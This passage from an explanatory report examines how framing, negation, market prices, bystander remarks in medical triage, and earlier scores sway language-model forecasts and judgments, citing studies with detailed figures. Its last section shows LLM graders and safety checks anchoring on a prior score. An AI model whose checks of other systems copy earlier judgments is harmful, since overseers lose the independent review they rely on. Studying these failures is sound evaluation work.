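A pair of answers fails the check if this measure is at least 0.01, which is roughly its value for answers of 50% and 60%. The port answers, 18% and 90%, score 0.014 and fail. Answers of 50% and 58% also add up to 108%, 8 points too many, but they score only 0.006 because a mismatch counts for more near 0 or 100%.

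OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed on 58% of pairs from forecasting platforms and 52% of pairs generated from news when the second question negated the first. It failed about as often, on 56% and 53%, when the second question paraphrased the first. So negation seems to have added little to the ordinary instability of the forecasts.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of GPT-5.1 with a search tool, using 1,587 ForecastBench questions from mid-2026. The average squared mismatch between the probabilities for a question and its negation was 0.047, equivalent to a typical gap of about 22 percentage points. The average was 0.077 for questions from prediction markets and 0.016 for questions from statistical datasets.

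Averaging ten runs of each question reduced the mismatch from 0.047 to 0.011. If the noise in separate runs is independent, averaging ten runs cuts its contribution to a tenth, so noise caused about 85% of the original mismatch. The rest corresponds to a stable gap of 8 or 9 percentage points. Because the mismatch is squared, we can't tell from it whether the answers tended to add up to more or less than 100%.

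Forecasts were also less accurate on the negated questions, with a Brier score of 0.176 against 0.152 for the originals. A consistent forecaster would get the same score on both. GPT-5.1 may sometimes have overlooked the negation, which would produce a few very large errors, but Yuan and colleagues don't test this.

Based on their figures, averaging the two wordings would have given a Brier score of 0.152 (the mean of the two scores, 0.164, minus a quarter of the squared mismatch), almost exactly the score of the original question alone. Asking the original question twice would probably have done better, scoring about 0.146 judging by the improvement from ten runs. A negated question is therefore more useful for detecting an unreliable forecast than for correcting it.

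Other tests found less incoherence. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) collected 14 related forecasts from gpt-oss-120b for each of 100 combinations of a stock and a day. The guaranteed profit from betting against them averaged only 0.2% of the stake and reached 1% in six cases. According to *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on checks involving mutually exclusive outcomes and chains of events in which one implies the next. Cho and Koshiyama found that five models rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone only 0 to 10% of the time. Models may know these rules well from textbooks, or the relation between the events may be easier to see.

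### Success rates and failure rates

The facts in a prompt can also be worded differently while the question stays the same, which psychologists call attribute framing. Jhang tested it with problems whose answers can be calculated. Suppose 60% of applicants belong to a group with a 35% success rate and the rest to a group with a 55% success rate. The overall success rate is 0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 55 = 43%. The negative version gives failure rates of 65% and 45% but still asks for the chance of success.

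Four models that answered directly differed by an average of 9.2 points between the two versions of the question. The difference disappeared when they were told to work through the arithmetic. In an earlier round, the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b showed almost no difference even when it answered directly. The negative version needs an extra subtraction, so at least part of the 9.2 points may come from careless arithmetic rather than a reaction to the word "failure". Most forecasting questions have no formula to work through, so the difference probably wouldn't disappear completely on them.

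A model can also read a probability correctly and still give advice that depends on how the probability is worded. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 scenarios about decisions in healthcare, finance, careers and law. One version of a scenario might describe a treatment as having an "80% chance of success" and the other a "20% chance of not succeeding". The models recommended the action, recommended against it, or answered "uncertain".

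The models' recommendations changed between the positive and negative versions in 32% of cases, but switched between yes and no in only 0.6%. In the most common change, a model was uncertain about the positive version but advised against the action in the negative one. GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation in 63% of cases, GPT-5 in 33% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 23%. The models also rated the action as riskier in the negative version, especially when the chance of success was low. In a follow-up, restating the probability in one standard form reduced the rate of changes from 34% to 7%, which suggests that the wording of the probability caused most of the changes.

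When a prompt states the base rate, rewording the question may still change a model's advice, even though the model reports the same probability. Cho and Koshiyama's models could all repeat a figure such as 25%, but a user who asks what to do about it may get different advice depending on whether the prompt mentions the 25% chance that the event will happen or the 75% chance that it won't.

### An extra sentence or a source label

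Cho and Koshiyama also added one favourable or unfavourable sentence to their scenarios. A founder might have "10 years of industry experience" or "no prior startup experience". The favourable sentences raised estimates by 13 to 15 points and the unfavourable ones lowered them by 7 to 10. The gap between the favourable and unfavourable versions was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet.

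The sentences add facts that a good forecaster should react to, though Cho and Koshiyama treat the change in probability as a framing effect. Near 50%, a swing of that size multiplies the odds of success by 2.3 to 2.9, and founders' experience could plausibly matter that much to a new company. Judging whether the models overreacted would require data on how founders with and without experience fare, which invented scenarios can't supply.

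Source labels raise a similar problem. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. Each model rated every statement once without a source and once with each of nine labels, some naming an AI model and others a person from a particular country, for 192,000 ratings in total.

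Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, at 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics, though this model agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they had that attribution.

In one case, DeepSeek Reasoner gave 85% agreement to a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when the prompt attributed it to "a person", and 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese author would be expected to support the One-China principle. The label seems to have led the model to judge whether the opinion suited its author instead of judging the argument.

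The study measures ratings of agreement, not probabilities. In a forecast, a source label can be legitimate evidence, since a port authority knows more than a stranger about the state of its own systems. The label should affect how much weight a claim gets, but nationality alone is rarely a good guide to that weight.

### When are two wordings equivalent?

Two answers must add up to 100% only if exactly one of the two outcomes has to occur. A three-day closure fits neither "the port will close for more than a week" nor "the port will stay open all year", so answers of 10% and 80% could both be right. OptimismBench mostly avoids this problem by making minimal changes in wording, such as "passes" and "does not pass". Questions that ask whether something will "succeed" or "fail" are more likely to have this problem, because a project can be postponed or end with a mixed result.

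Some wordings also hint at the answer the questioner expects. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) notes that "Is it not correct that...?" can encourage a model to agree, and mainly uses pairs such as "Is it true that" and "Is it false that" instead. Another benchmark, *FramingQA* (2026), builds an assumption into the question, which can be false. For instance, asking how long a port will stay closed after next year's cyberattack assumes the attack will happen. Accepting that premise is a different error from mishandling a negation.

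Even when two questions are exact opposites, which one a person asks can be evidence, because people tend to ask about events they have some reason to consider. If someone who knows a project asks whether it will fail, there may have been warning signs, and a model that slightly raises its estimate of failure could be reasoning well. If it also raises its estimate of success when someone asks about success, its two answers will add up to more than 100%. The evidence would not have to be strong. For an event with a 50% chance, half of GPT-5.4-mini's Skew raises the answer to about 56.5%, which is justified if people are 1.3 times as likely to ask about an event when it is going to happen as when it is not.

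That defence is weak for OptimismBench, because the models were instructed to use only the information in the scenario. It is also weak for forecasting platforms, because only 15% of the questions in Lu and Zhang's sample resolved as "yes". The fact that a question had been asked about an event was, if anything, a reason to lower the event's probability.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that questions written from news articles tend to be about events that happened, since articles mostly report what occurred. Very specific questions have the opposite problem, because their many conditions are unlikely to all come true. A model could use such clues to score well on a benchmark without knowing anything about the events.

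Asking both questions in one conversation removes most of this ambiguity. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests ForecastBench questions in separate chats and together in one chat. In separate chats, a model sees only one wording and might reasonably read something into it. In a single chat where both questions are visible from the start, it has the same evidence for both answers. If it then gives 60% and 50% to two outcomes of which exactly one must occur, it has made a mistake, because someone who bought bets on both at those prices would pay €1.10 for a certain return of €1.

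## What happens when a model is shown the crowd's forecast?

A crowd forecast, either a market price or the median of many human forecasts, is the most important informative anchor in practice because developers deliberately put it into prompts. Models usually become more accurate when given one. But few current systems are clearly more accurate than the market price itself, and at least one would have done better by moving its forecasts further towards the price.

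### GPT-4 and Claude 2 after seeing the human median

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test on 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast each question three times. After each forecast, the researchers gave the model the median human forecast and asked it to revise its answer if necessary. They also told it that a single forecaster rarely beats the crowd, but that crowds are sometimes wrong.

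GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's first forecast with the human median would have worked slightly better, scoring 0.13 and 0.14. Both differences were statistically significant, but the tests treated the 93 forecasts from each model as independent, although they covered only 31 questions.

The models revised their forecasts more when they had started further from the median, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.87 between the initial gap and the size of the revision. These correlations don't show that the models moved the right distance, because a model that always moved a tenth of the way to the median would have a correlation of 1, and so would one that always moved nine tenths.

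### What current systems gain from a price

ForecastBench supplies a crowd forecast with each market question. It records the forecast when the question is created, typically ten days before models' forecasts are due, so it may be out of date by then. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a system that can include the crowd forecast in its prompt. Including it raised the system's accuracy by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. This gain is averaged over all questions, including those about statistical data, which have no crowd forecast, so the gain on market questions was presumably larger.

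Murphy also compared the full system with copying the market price on 200 questions. The system scored 94.8 and the price 90.6, a statistically significant difference. In a later version of the paper, the scores on the same questions are 83.8 and 81.5 (Brier scores of 0.026 and 0.034), and the difference is no longer significant.

A change of scoring rule probably explains much of this. The earlier version used the average distance between forecast and outcome, which is not a proper scoring rule. If an event has a 10% chance of happening, the expected distance is 0.18 for an accurate forecast of 10% but only 0.10 for a forecast of 0%. A system could therefore beat an accurate price by being overconfident, especially since only about 12% of these questions resolved as "yes". The later version uses squared errors, which remove that advantage.

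Models can also be too cautious when the market price is close to 0% or 100%. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* found that most models stayed near the market data in their prompts but rarely matched its most extreme probabilities, although GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed it more closely. Developers can cause the same problem through the prompt. Murphy's prompt allows only probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, so a model that sees a price of 1% has to report at least 5%, and a later calibration step has to correct it.

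Murphy let the model look up 60 days of price history on two platforms, hoping it would learn when to trust the market, but this seemed to add nothing to ordinary web search.

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, tested whether it matters how the prompt presents the market price. They used 856 markets on the betting site Kalshi about whether a company would mention a given word in its next earnings call, where executives discuss quarterly results. GPT-5.1 received recent news, the transcript of the previous call and, in some versions of the prompt, the market price from a week before the call.

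| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 without the price | 0.199 |
| GPT-5.1 with the price as one more piece of context | 0.167 |
| GPT-5.1 told to start from the price and revise it | 0.147 |
| Price alone | 0.140 |
| 70% price, 30% revised forecast | 0.139 |

The instruction to start from the price made a large difference, although the model had the same information without it. Even so, copying the price would have been more accurate. The mixture in the last row beat the price by only 0.001. The price was closer to the outcome in 42 of the 70 cases where it and the revised forecast fell on opposite sides of 50%.

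A market price in the prompt can also make a weak forecaster look strong. Alur and colleagues ran their system on 76 market questions from ForecastBench. Without search, its Brier score was 0.116. Adding the price improved the score to 0.103, which was 42% of the improvement from search alone, but the price by itself scored better still, at 0.096. Good results with a price are therefore poor evidence of how well a model would forecast a new kind of risk that has no market.

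### How much weight should the price get?

Suppose a model makes a forecast $p$ without seeing the crowd forecast $c$, and someone then combines the two into $wc + (1-w)p$. Let $B_p$ and $B_c$ be the Brier scores of the model and the crowd, and let $D$ be the average squared gap between their forecasts. The combined forecast has a Brier score of

$$wB_c + (1-w)B_p - w(1-w)D$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the weight on the crowd that minimises error:

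$$w^* = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{B_p - B_c}{2D}$$

If the model and the crowd are equally accurate, each should get half the weight. The crowd's weight should increase with its lead in accuracy, and it should get all the weight once that lead is as large as $D$, because the model's departures from the price then contain no useful information. Unlike the precision formula for the anchoring index, this formula doesn't assume that the model and the crowd make independent errors.

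Alur and colleagues estimated the best weights with a regression that predicted outcomes from their system's forecast and the market price. The two weights had to add up to 1. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| Questions | Weight on the system | Weight on the price | Brier score: system | Brier score: price | Brier score: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 from heavily traded markets | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) | 0.67 (0.53 to 0.80) | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
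| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.58) | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

On the heavily traded markets, the scores imply that $D$ was about 0.043, which corresponds to a typical gap of 21 percentage points between the system and the price. The formula gives a weight of 0.5 + 0.015/0.086, or 0.67, the same weight as in the regression. The intervals may be too narrow, because the 1,610 questions come from only 322 markets, each sampled on five dates.

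The best weight can be much higher. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) gave current models news about 150 market questions that opened in September 2026, but hid each question's own price so that the models couldn't copy it. It then mixed the models' forecasts with the price. Accuracy improved as the price's weight rose, and no mixture beat the price alone, which scored 0.176. The models' forecasts apparently added nothing to the market price. The sample is small, though, and leaves out questions on which the market was already confident.

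The same reasoning suggests that GPT-5.1 gave the price too little weight when Kim and colleagues presented it as ordinary context. A mixture can't score worse than the weighted average of its parts, because the term with $D$ only lowers the score. GPT-5.1's forecast without the price scored 0.199 and the price itself scored 0.140, so a fixed mixture of the two could score as badly as 0.167 only if the price had a weight of 0.54 or less. More weight would have reduced the error. This is only a rough estimate, because GPT-5.1 probably didn't use the same weight on every question, and random variation between runs would also have worsened its score.

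### Counting the price twice

These formulas assume that the model hasn't already seen the price. If it has, anyone who combines its forecast with the price counts the price twice.

In the earlier example, a shipping company should buy backup capacity if the risk of a port closure is above 12%. Suppose a model would put the risk at 4% from its own research, while a prediction market puts it at 16%. The model sees the market price and gives it a weight of 0.6, so it answers 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2%. An analyst who doesn't know that the model has already used the price takes the simple average of the model's answer and the price, and gets 13.6%. The price now has a weight of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the company buys the backup, which is a mistake if 0.6 was the right weight.

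A developer can avoid this by choosing the second weight from past results. If the model already gives the price a weight of $w$ and the total should be $W$, the price should get a further weight of

$$\frac{W-w}{1-w}$$

If the price should have a total weight of 0.67 and the model's forecast already gives it 0.6, the weight added by mixing in the price should be only 0.175. Kim and colleagues tuned their mixture on separate questions, so the tuning allowed for the price already in the model's forecast. Their 0.7 is only the weight added by mixing. If the revised forecast already had a weight of 0.6 on the price, the total would be 0.88.

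Double counting may also explain the second row of the regression table. Alur and colleagues conclude that the price added no useful signal on the 76 ForecastBench questions, because the regression gave it a small weight and the combination did worse than the system alone. But they also report that adding the price to the system's prompt improved its score on these questions from 0.085 to 0.075. The forecast in the regression also scored 0.075, so it probably already included the price. If so, the regression shows only that the price added little the second time. The estimate of this additional weight is also imprecise, since there were only 76 questions, and its interval extends to 0.58.

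A model can see the market price even when the prompt leaves it out, because news articles often quote betting odds. In their tests without a price, Alur and colleagues blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets. Tao and colleagues removed any search result that showed the price for the question being forecast. Without such filters, the market price may influence a forecast that looks independent.

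### When every forecaster sees the same price

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) explains that averaging several forecasts works because their errors are partly independent and so partly cancel. If every forecaster sees the same market price, their forecasts all share its error, and averaging can't remove it.

A simple calculation shows how large the loss could be. Here, a forecast's error is its distance from the probability best supported by all the available evidence. Suppose the price has a typical error of 10 percentage points, each of ten forecasters has a typical error of 20 points, and all these errors are independent. For a forecaster working alone, the best weight on the price is 20²/(20² + 10²), or 0.8, which reduces the typical error to 8.9 points. If all ten use that weight, averaging their answers reduces the error only to 8.1 points.

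If the ten forecasters don't see the price, their average has a typical error of 20/√10, or 6.3 points. Adding the price afterwards with a weight of 0.29 reduces this to 5.3 points. The weight that makes sense for a single forecaster is therefore far too high for the group's average.

The loss is probably smaller for language models, because their errors are already partly correlated. Ten runs of one model share the same training and often find the same articles. If their errors were identical, averaging would not help, and a weight of 0.8 would be right for the group too. Douven asked 15 different models for forecasts without showing them a price, so that study doesn't measure how much a shared price would reduce their independence.

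Seeing the crowd's forecast also influences human forecasters. Metaculus hides the median from its forecasters for a while after a question opens. Schoenegger and colleagues collected the medians for their test after Metaculus had revealed them, partly to give the forecasters time to react. The delay may have made those medians more accurate, but the judgments behind them were no longer independent.

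A developer who runs a model several times can keep the market price out of the prompt and combine it with the forecasts once at the end. But a large gap between the model's estimate and the price may mean the model missed evidence, and a model that never sees the price can't respond to the gap by searching for what it missed. One compromise is to record the first forecast, show the model the price, and let it search again. The developer would then need to estimate the final weights from past questions, because the revised forecasts would no longer be independent.

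### Useful deference or anchoring?

To test whether a model uses a market price as evidence or just anchors on any number it is shown, a researcher could change the price and its stated source while keeping the question the same.

Suppose a model answers 24% when the prompt gives a market price of 20%, and 36% when the prompt gives a price of 40%. At least one of these prices is false, but the model can't check them if the researcher blocks access to the real one. The answer rises by 12 points when the price rises by 20, so the anchoring index is 12/20, meaning the model gives the price a weight of 0.6.

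The researcher could then repeat the test with different labels. If the prompt attributes the same numbers to a random number generator, the weight should fall to zero. If it describes them as prices from before an important news event, the weight should fall, but not necessarily to zero. To find the right weight for old prices, the researcher can compute their Brier score on resolved questions and put it into the formula for $w^*$. A model that gives the numbers a weight of 0.6 under every label is anchoring, even if 0.6 is right for current prices.

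A brief search found no study that has done this with false, outdated or relabelled market prices, though one may exist. Jhang's comparison of random and supposedly reliable sources partly addresses the question for factual questions, but it can't show whether a model would give a real market price the right weight.

Kim and colleagues ran the closest test with real prices. They varied only whether the prompt told GPT-5.1 to treat the market price as a starting point. The model knew in both cases that the number was a market price, so a forecaster that judged the price by its reliability should have used it in much the same way. The Brier score improved from 0.167 to 0.147, which suggests that the instruction considerably changed how much weight the model gave the price.

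Finding the best weight takes far more data than measuring the weight a model uses. In the regression by Alur and colleagues, almost any weight on the market price up to 0.58 was plausible with 76 questions, and even with 1,610 questions the plausible range was 0.53 to 0.80. Hardly any questions about catastrophic risks have resolved, so a developer would have to use a weight estimated from more ordinary events, where markets may be more or less reliable.

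## Can a remark by a bystander change how urgent a case is judged?

Patients who ask for medical advice often mention remarks by other people, such as a friend saying that a pain is probably nothing. Unlike a market price, such a remark has no track record that a developer could use to work out how much weight it deserves. In early 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested whether these remarks affect ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for medical questions. The remarks changed its advice in some borderline cases, but the evidence that they made the advice less urgent is weaker than press reports suggested.

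### The test of ChatGPT Health

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that began two days after the product's launch. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that also gave findings such as vital signs and blood tests. For each of these 60 cases, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. Three physicians set the right answers using clinical guidelines. Half the cases were clear, with one right level, and half were borderline, with two acceptable adjacent levels.

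*Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*, a supplement to the study, describes a borderline case in which a 45-year-old has had two spells of numbness in the left arm this week and now feels well. The spells may be brief interruptions of the brain's blood supply, which can precede a stroke, so the patient needs to see a specialist within 24 hours. If a clinic can guarantee an appointment by the next day, the patient can go there. Otherwise, the patient should go to the emergency department. The chatbot can't know whether a clinic can guarantee that appointment.

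Each case appeared in 16 versions, for 960 responses in total. The versions combined four details: the patient's race, the patient's gender, an obstacle to getting care, and a remark by a friend or relative playing the symptoms down. The published prompt template has a placeholder for the remark right after the patient's age and gender.

The table shows how often the advice in borderline cases differed from the chatbot's baseline answer to the same case. Each percentage is based on 240 responses.

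| Detail that varied | Advice shifted without it | Advice shifted with it |
|---|---|---|
| Remark by a friend or relative | 8 (3.3%) | 32 (13.3%) |
| Obstacle to getting care | 17 (7.1%) | 23 (9.6%) |
| Patient is Black | 23 (9.6%) | 17 (7.1%) |
| Patient is a woman | 18 (7.5%) | 22 (9.2%) |

Only the remark had a statistically significant effect.

### What an odds ratio of 11.7 means

Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 for the effect of the remark, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 36.6. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a shift has a 5% chance without the remark, its odds are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 11.7 gives odds of 0.62, which is a probability of 38%. The ends of the interval give 16% and 66%.

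Medical Brief reported that the friend's remark made the chatbot "nearly 12 times more likely to downplay symptoms". That figure is the increase in the odds of a shift, but shifts became only four times as common. Medical Brief also assumed that every shift was towards less urgent care.

Even the odds ratio calculated directly from the table is only 4.5. The published figure of 11.7 is higher because it comes from a statistical model that allows the advice to shift more easily in some cases than in others. Suppose that six of the 30 borderline cases produced all 40 shifts. Each case had eight responses with the remark and eight without, so the advice in those six would have shifted in 8 of 48 responses without the remark (17%) and 32 of 48 with it (67%). The odds would rise from 0.2 to 2, a ratio of 10. The gap between 4.5 and 11.7 therefore suggests that the remark had a strong effect on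 a few cases and little or none on most. A different set of scenarios could easily give a different result.

### Did the remark make the advice less urgent?

In their reply to the journal's reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues say that 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. A fair coin tossed 40 times would give at least 21 heads about 44% of the time. The 40 include eight shifts that happened without the remark, so between 13 and 21 of the 32 shifts with the remark were towards less urgent care. If a friend's reassurance made the advice less urgent, nearly all 32 should have been in that direction.

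Two things could make this less damaging. If most baseline answers were already at the lower acceptable level, the chatbot had little room to move down. One reviewer described the remarks as "false reassurance/alarm". If some were alarming, an upward shift could also have followed the remark, although the abstract mentions only friends and family who minimised symptoms.

The shifts were mostly harmless by the study's standard. Only 3 of the 480 borderline responses, with or without the remark, recommended less than the lowest safe level of care.

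Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that borderline cases are more open to influence because the right answer is uncertain. Owusu and Feldman likewise found that less certain models move further towards an irrelevant number. But the four-level scale could produce the same pattern even if every case were equally open to influence. Suppose the chatbot in effect rates urgency from 0 to 100 and recommends the emergency department above 60. A remark that lowers every rating by 5 points changes the advice for a case rated 63 but not for one rated 90.

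### The 52% of emergencies

The study's most widely reported finding, which is separate from the effect of the remark, is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than they required. The figure comes from 64 responses about two conditions. The chatbot under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. In a later run on stroke, meningitis and two other classic emergencies, it made no such errors in 128 responses.

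One reviewer objected that two conditions were too few and pointed out that 960 responses are not 960 separate tests when most of the added details hardly affect the answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted both points.

The small number of emergencies also limits what the study can show about the remark's effect in clear cases. Among clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or an emergency department, the chatbot under-triaged in 20 of 112 responses without the remark and 15 of 112 with it. These totals are weak evidence that it resisted the remark, because 33 of the 35 errors came from asthma and ketoacidosis, and the chatbot already got asthma wrong so often that the remark could hardly make it worse. The cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours are better evidence of resistance, because the chatbot under-triaged them in only 2 of 160 responses.

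In emergencies, reassuring clinical details may have done more harm than reassurance from friends. When the prompt included blood tests that confirmed ketoacidosis, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the case in 5 of 16 responses, compared with none of 16 when the prompt included only symptoms. It described the patient's vital signs and ability to sip fluids as "reassuring". In a case about suicidal thoughts, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt had no test results and in none of 16 when it included normal blood tests, which carry no information about suicide risk. Further scenarios showed no consistent pattern, and in one the banner appeared more often with test results.

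### OpenAI's reply and a partial replication

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said it built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The study's prompt told the chatbot to pick an urgency level even if it would normally ask a question first.

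Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) had no access to ChatGPT Health, so in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* they tested a similar objection on five general-purpose models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for an asthma attack in only 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter from A to D, but in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. An expanded version of their paper found that triage was worse in free text on the original emergency cases, with six models under-triaging in 50% of responses, compared with 17% in the original format. In every free-text error, the model advised seeing a doctor the same day, usually with conditions for going to the emergency department sooner.

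The answer format affects the measured error rate, but not in a consistent direction. OpenAI is right that a single exchange is a poor guide to a whole conversation, but this doesn't show that the conversation would end in safer advice. Newer models may also do better. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test of respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses.

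Fraile Navarro and colleagues also gave two models the original asthma and ketoacidosis prompts, in the versions without test results. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department every time, with or without the remark. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it for ketoacidosis in all 8 responses without the remark, but in only 1 of 8 with it. For asthma, the number fell from 5 of 8 to 2 of 8, which could be chance.

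The ketoacidosis result is better evidence than anything in the original study that a remark can make advice less urgent, because the change is large and all in one direction. It also comes from a clear emergency, where a remark was not expected to change the advice. But it covers only one case and one model, which Anthropic has since replaced.

### Would any remark have had the same effect?

Adding a friend's remark also makes the prompt longer and more conversational, which could change the answer whatever the friend thinks. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, separated these effects in eight older models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran tests for nine biases from the suite by Malberg and colleagues, each in three ways: alone, after a neutral user message, and after a message in which the user reasoned in a biased way.

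Biased messages raised the average bias score in six of the eight models, mostly because adding any message raised it. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.350 with no message, 0.436 after a neutral one and 0.401 after a biased one. The biased content therefore lowered its score by 0.035, but a study without the neutral message would have attributed a rise of 0.051 to the user's bias. The content had a similar effect in most of the other models, though it raised the score in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anchoring scores barely changed with what the user said.

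These scores measure how much a model's answers changed between the control and treatment versions of a separate test, so they don't show whether the model adopted the user's opinion. Weerasekara and colleagues also averaged absolute values. Erratic answers inflate that average on this suite, so a message that only made the answers less consistent would appear to increase bias.

Ramaswamy and colleagues didn't include a neutral remark, such as a friend offering to drive the patient home. The sentence about an obstacle to getting care is a partial substitute, since it also lengthens the prompt. Adding it raised the number of shifts only from 17 to 23, which suggests that the friend's remark did more than add words. A neutral remark about the same friend would be a better control, especially since the shifts went in both directions.

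### How much should a friend's opinion count?

A friend's remark is evidence, and a clinician would give it some weight too. The friend may know that the patient is talking normally or has had the same symptoms before. ChatGPT Health was even instructed to base its answer only on the information in the message, which included the remark. In the terms used for numerical anchors, the remark is an informative anchor, though probably a weak one.

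Suppose a clinician thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient has an emergency, and sends anyone above 5% to hospital. Friends say "it's probably nothing" in 60% of harmless cases and 40% of emergencies. The remark multiplies the odds of an emergency by 40/60, which lowers the probability from 20% to about 14%. The clinician should be slightly less worried but give the same advice. To bring the probability below 5%, the remark would have to be almost five times as common in harmless cases as in emergencies.

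If the friend knows only the symptoms that the patient has already described, the remark should get even less weight, because counting both would count the same evidence twice.

A model can change its advice after a remark without giving the remark too much weight, because weak evidence can reasonably decide between two levels of care that are almost equally good. A more informative test would be to ask the model for the probability of an emergency with and without the remark, and compare the change with records of how often reassured patients turned out to be seriously ill. If the probability falls more than the records justify, the model overreacted.

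A researcher without such records could vary who makes the remark, as in the proposed test with relabelled market prices. Reassurance from a nurse who has examined the patient should lower the probability much more than the same words from a friend who has only read about the symptoms in a text.

Some cases need neither test. A friend can't see how acidic someone's blood is, so once blood tests have confirmed ketoacidosis, no reassurance from a friend should keep the patient from going to hospital. The prompts that changed Claude Opus 4.6's advice gave only symptoms, so the diagnosis was slightly uncertain. A clinician who reviewed answers for the expanded paper thought recommending same-day care with clear emergency warnings was a defensible first reply to such a patient. Even so, it is hard to see what a friend could know that would justify a drop in emergency recommendations from 8 out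 of 8 to 1 out of 8.

The same comparison of speakers would also work in software security, where teams rank reported vulnerabilities by urgency. A report might include a developer's comment that nobody could exploit the flaw in practice. The developer knows the code better than a patient's friend knows medicine, but may also want to avoid an urgent repair. A model ranking the report should therefore give the comment more weight if the developer explains which safeguard blocks the attack than if the developer only says not to worry.

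## What do these biases do to automated safety assessment?

A model that assesses safety may see many earlier judgments, such as a developer's comment on a vulnerability report or, when it grades another system's output, the result of an earlier check. A model that estimates the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks usually starts from someone's estimate of the risk without AI. In the largest experiment on graders, showing an earlier score lowered most models' scores, and an earlier wrong label made one model half as likely to correct a mistake. Risk estimates also contain several obvious anchors, but the main studies of these estimates haven't measured how much the anchors shift them.

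### A grader that sees an earlier score

Companies use graders to filter content and to decide whether a draft needs revision. When a grader scores the revised draft, the earlier score may still be in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tests how that earlier score affects the new one. GPT-5.2 wrote 20 texts of decent quality for the test, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight other models, all since superseded, graded each text from 0 to 5, with 4 or more counting as acceptance.

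The first version of the prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. The second added that the text was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and a "prior score" drawn at random between 0 and 3.99. Each text stayed the same across all three. The experiment made 100 calls for each combination of model, text, prompt and temperature, or 192,000 in total. The table compares the third version with the first.

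| Grader | Change in average score | Change in share accepted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The fall in score is statistically significant for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, whose rise in acceptance could be chance. The size of the shift is less certain than the number of calls suggests, because there were only 20 texts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 95% interval is −1.14 to −0.25.

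A small shift in a score matters most near a cut-off, as it does between levels of urgency in triage. Gemma's scores fell only about a quarter as much as DeepSeek-R1's, but its acceptance rate fell more. A developer who checks only whether average scores are stable could miss the fall in acceptance rate.

The score was random, but the prompt presented it as a real earlier evaluation, so giving it some weight wasn't necessarily unreasonable. Still, each grader was given the whole revision, so the old score should have added little. A company that runs a second check also generally wants an independent opinion, which it doesn't get if the second grader partly copies the first.

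### Why the presence of a score mattered more than its size

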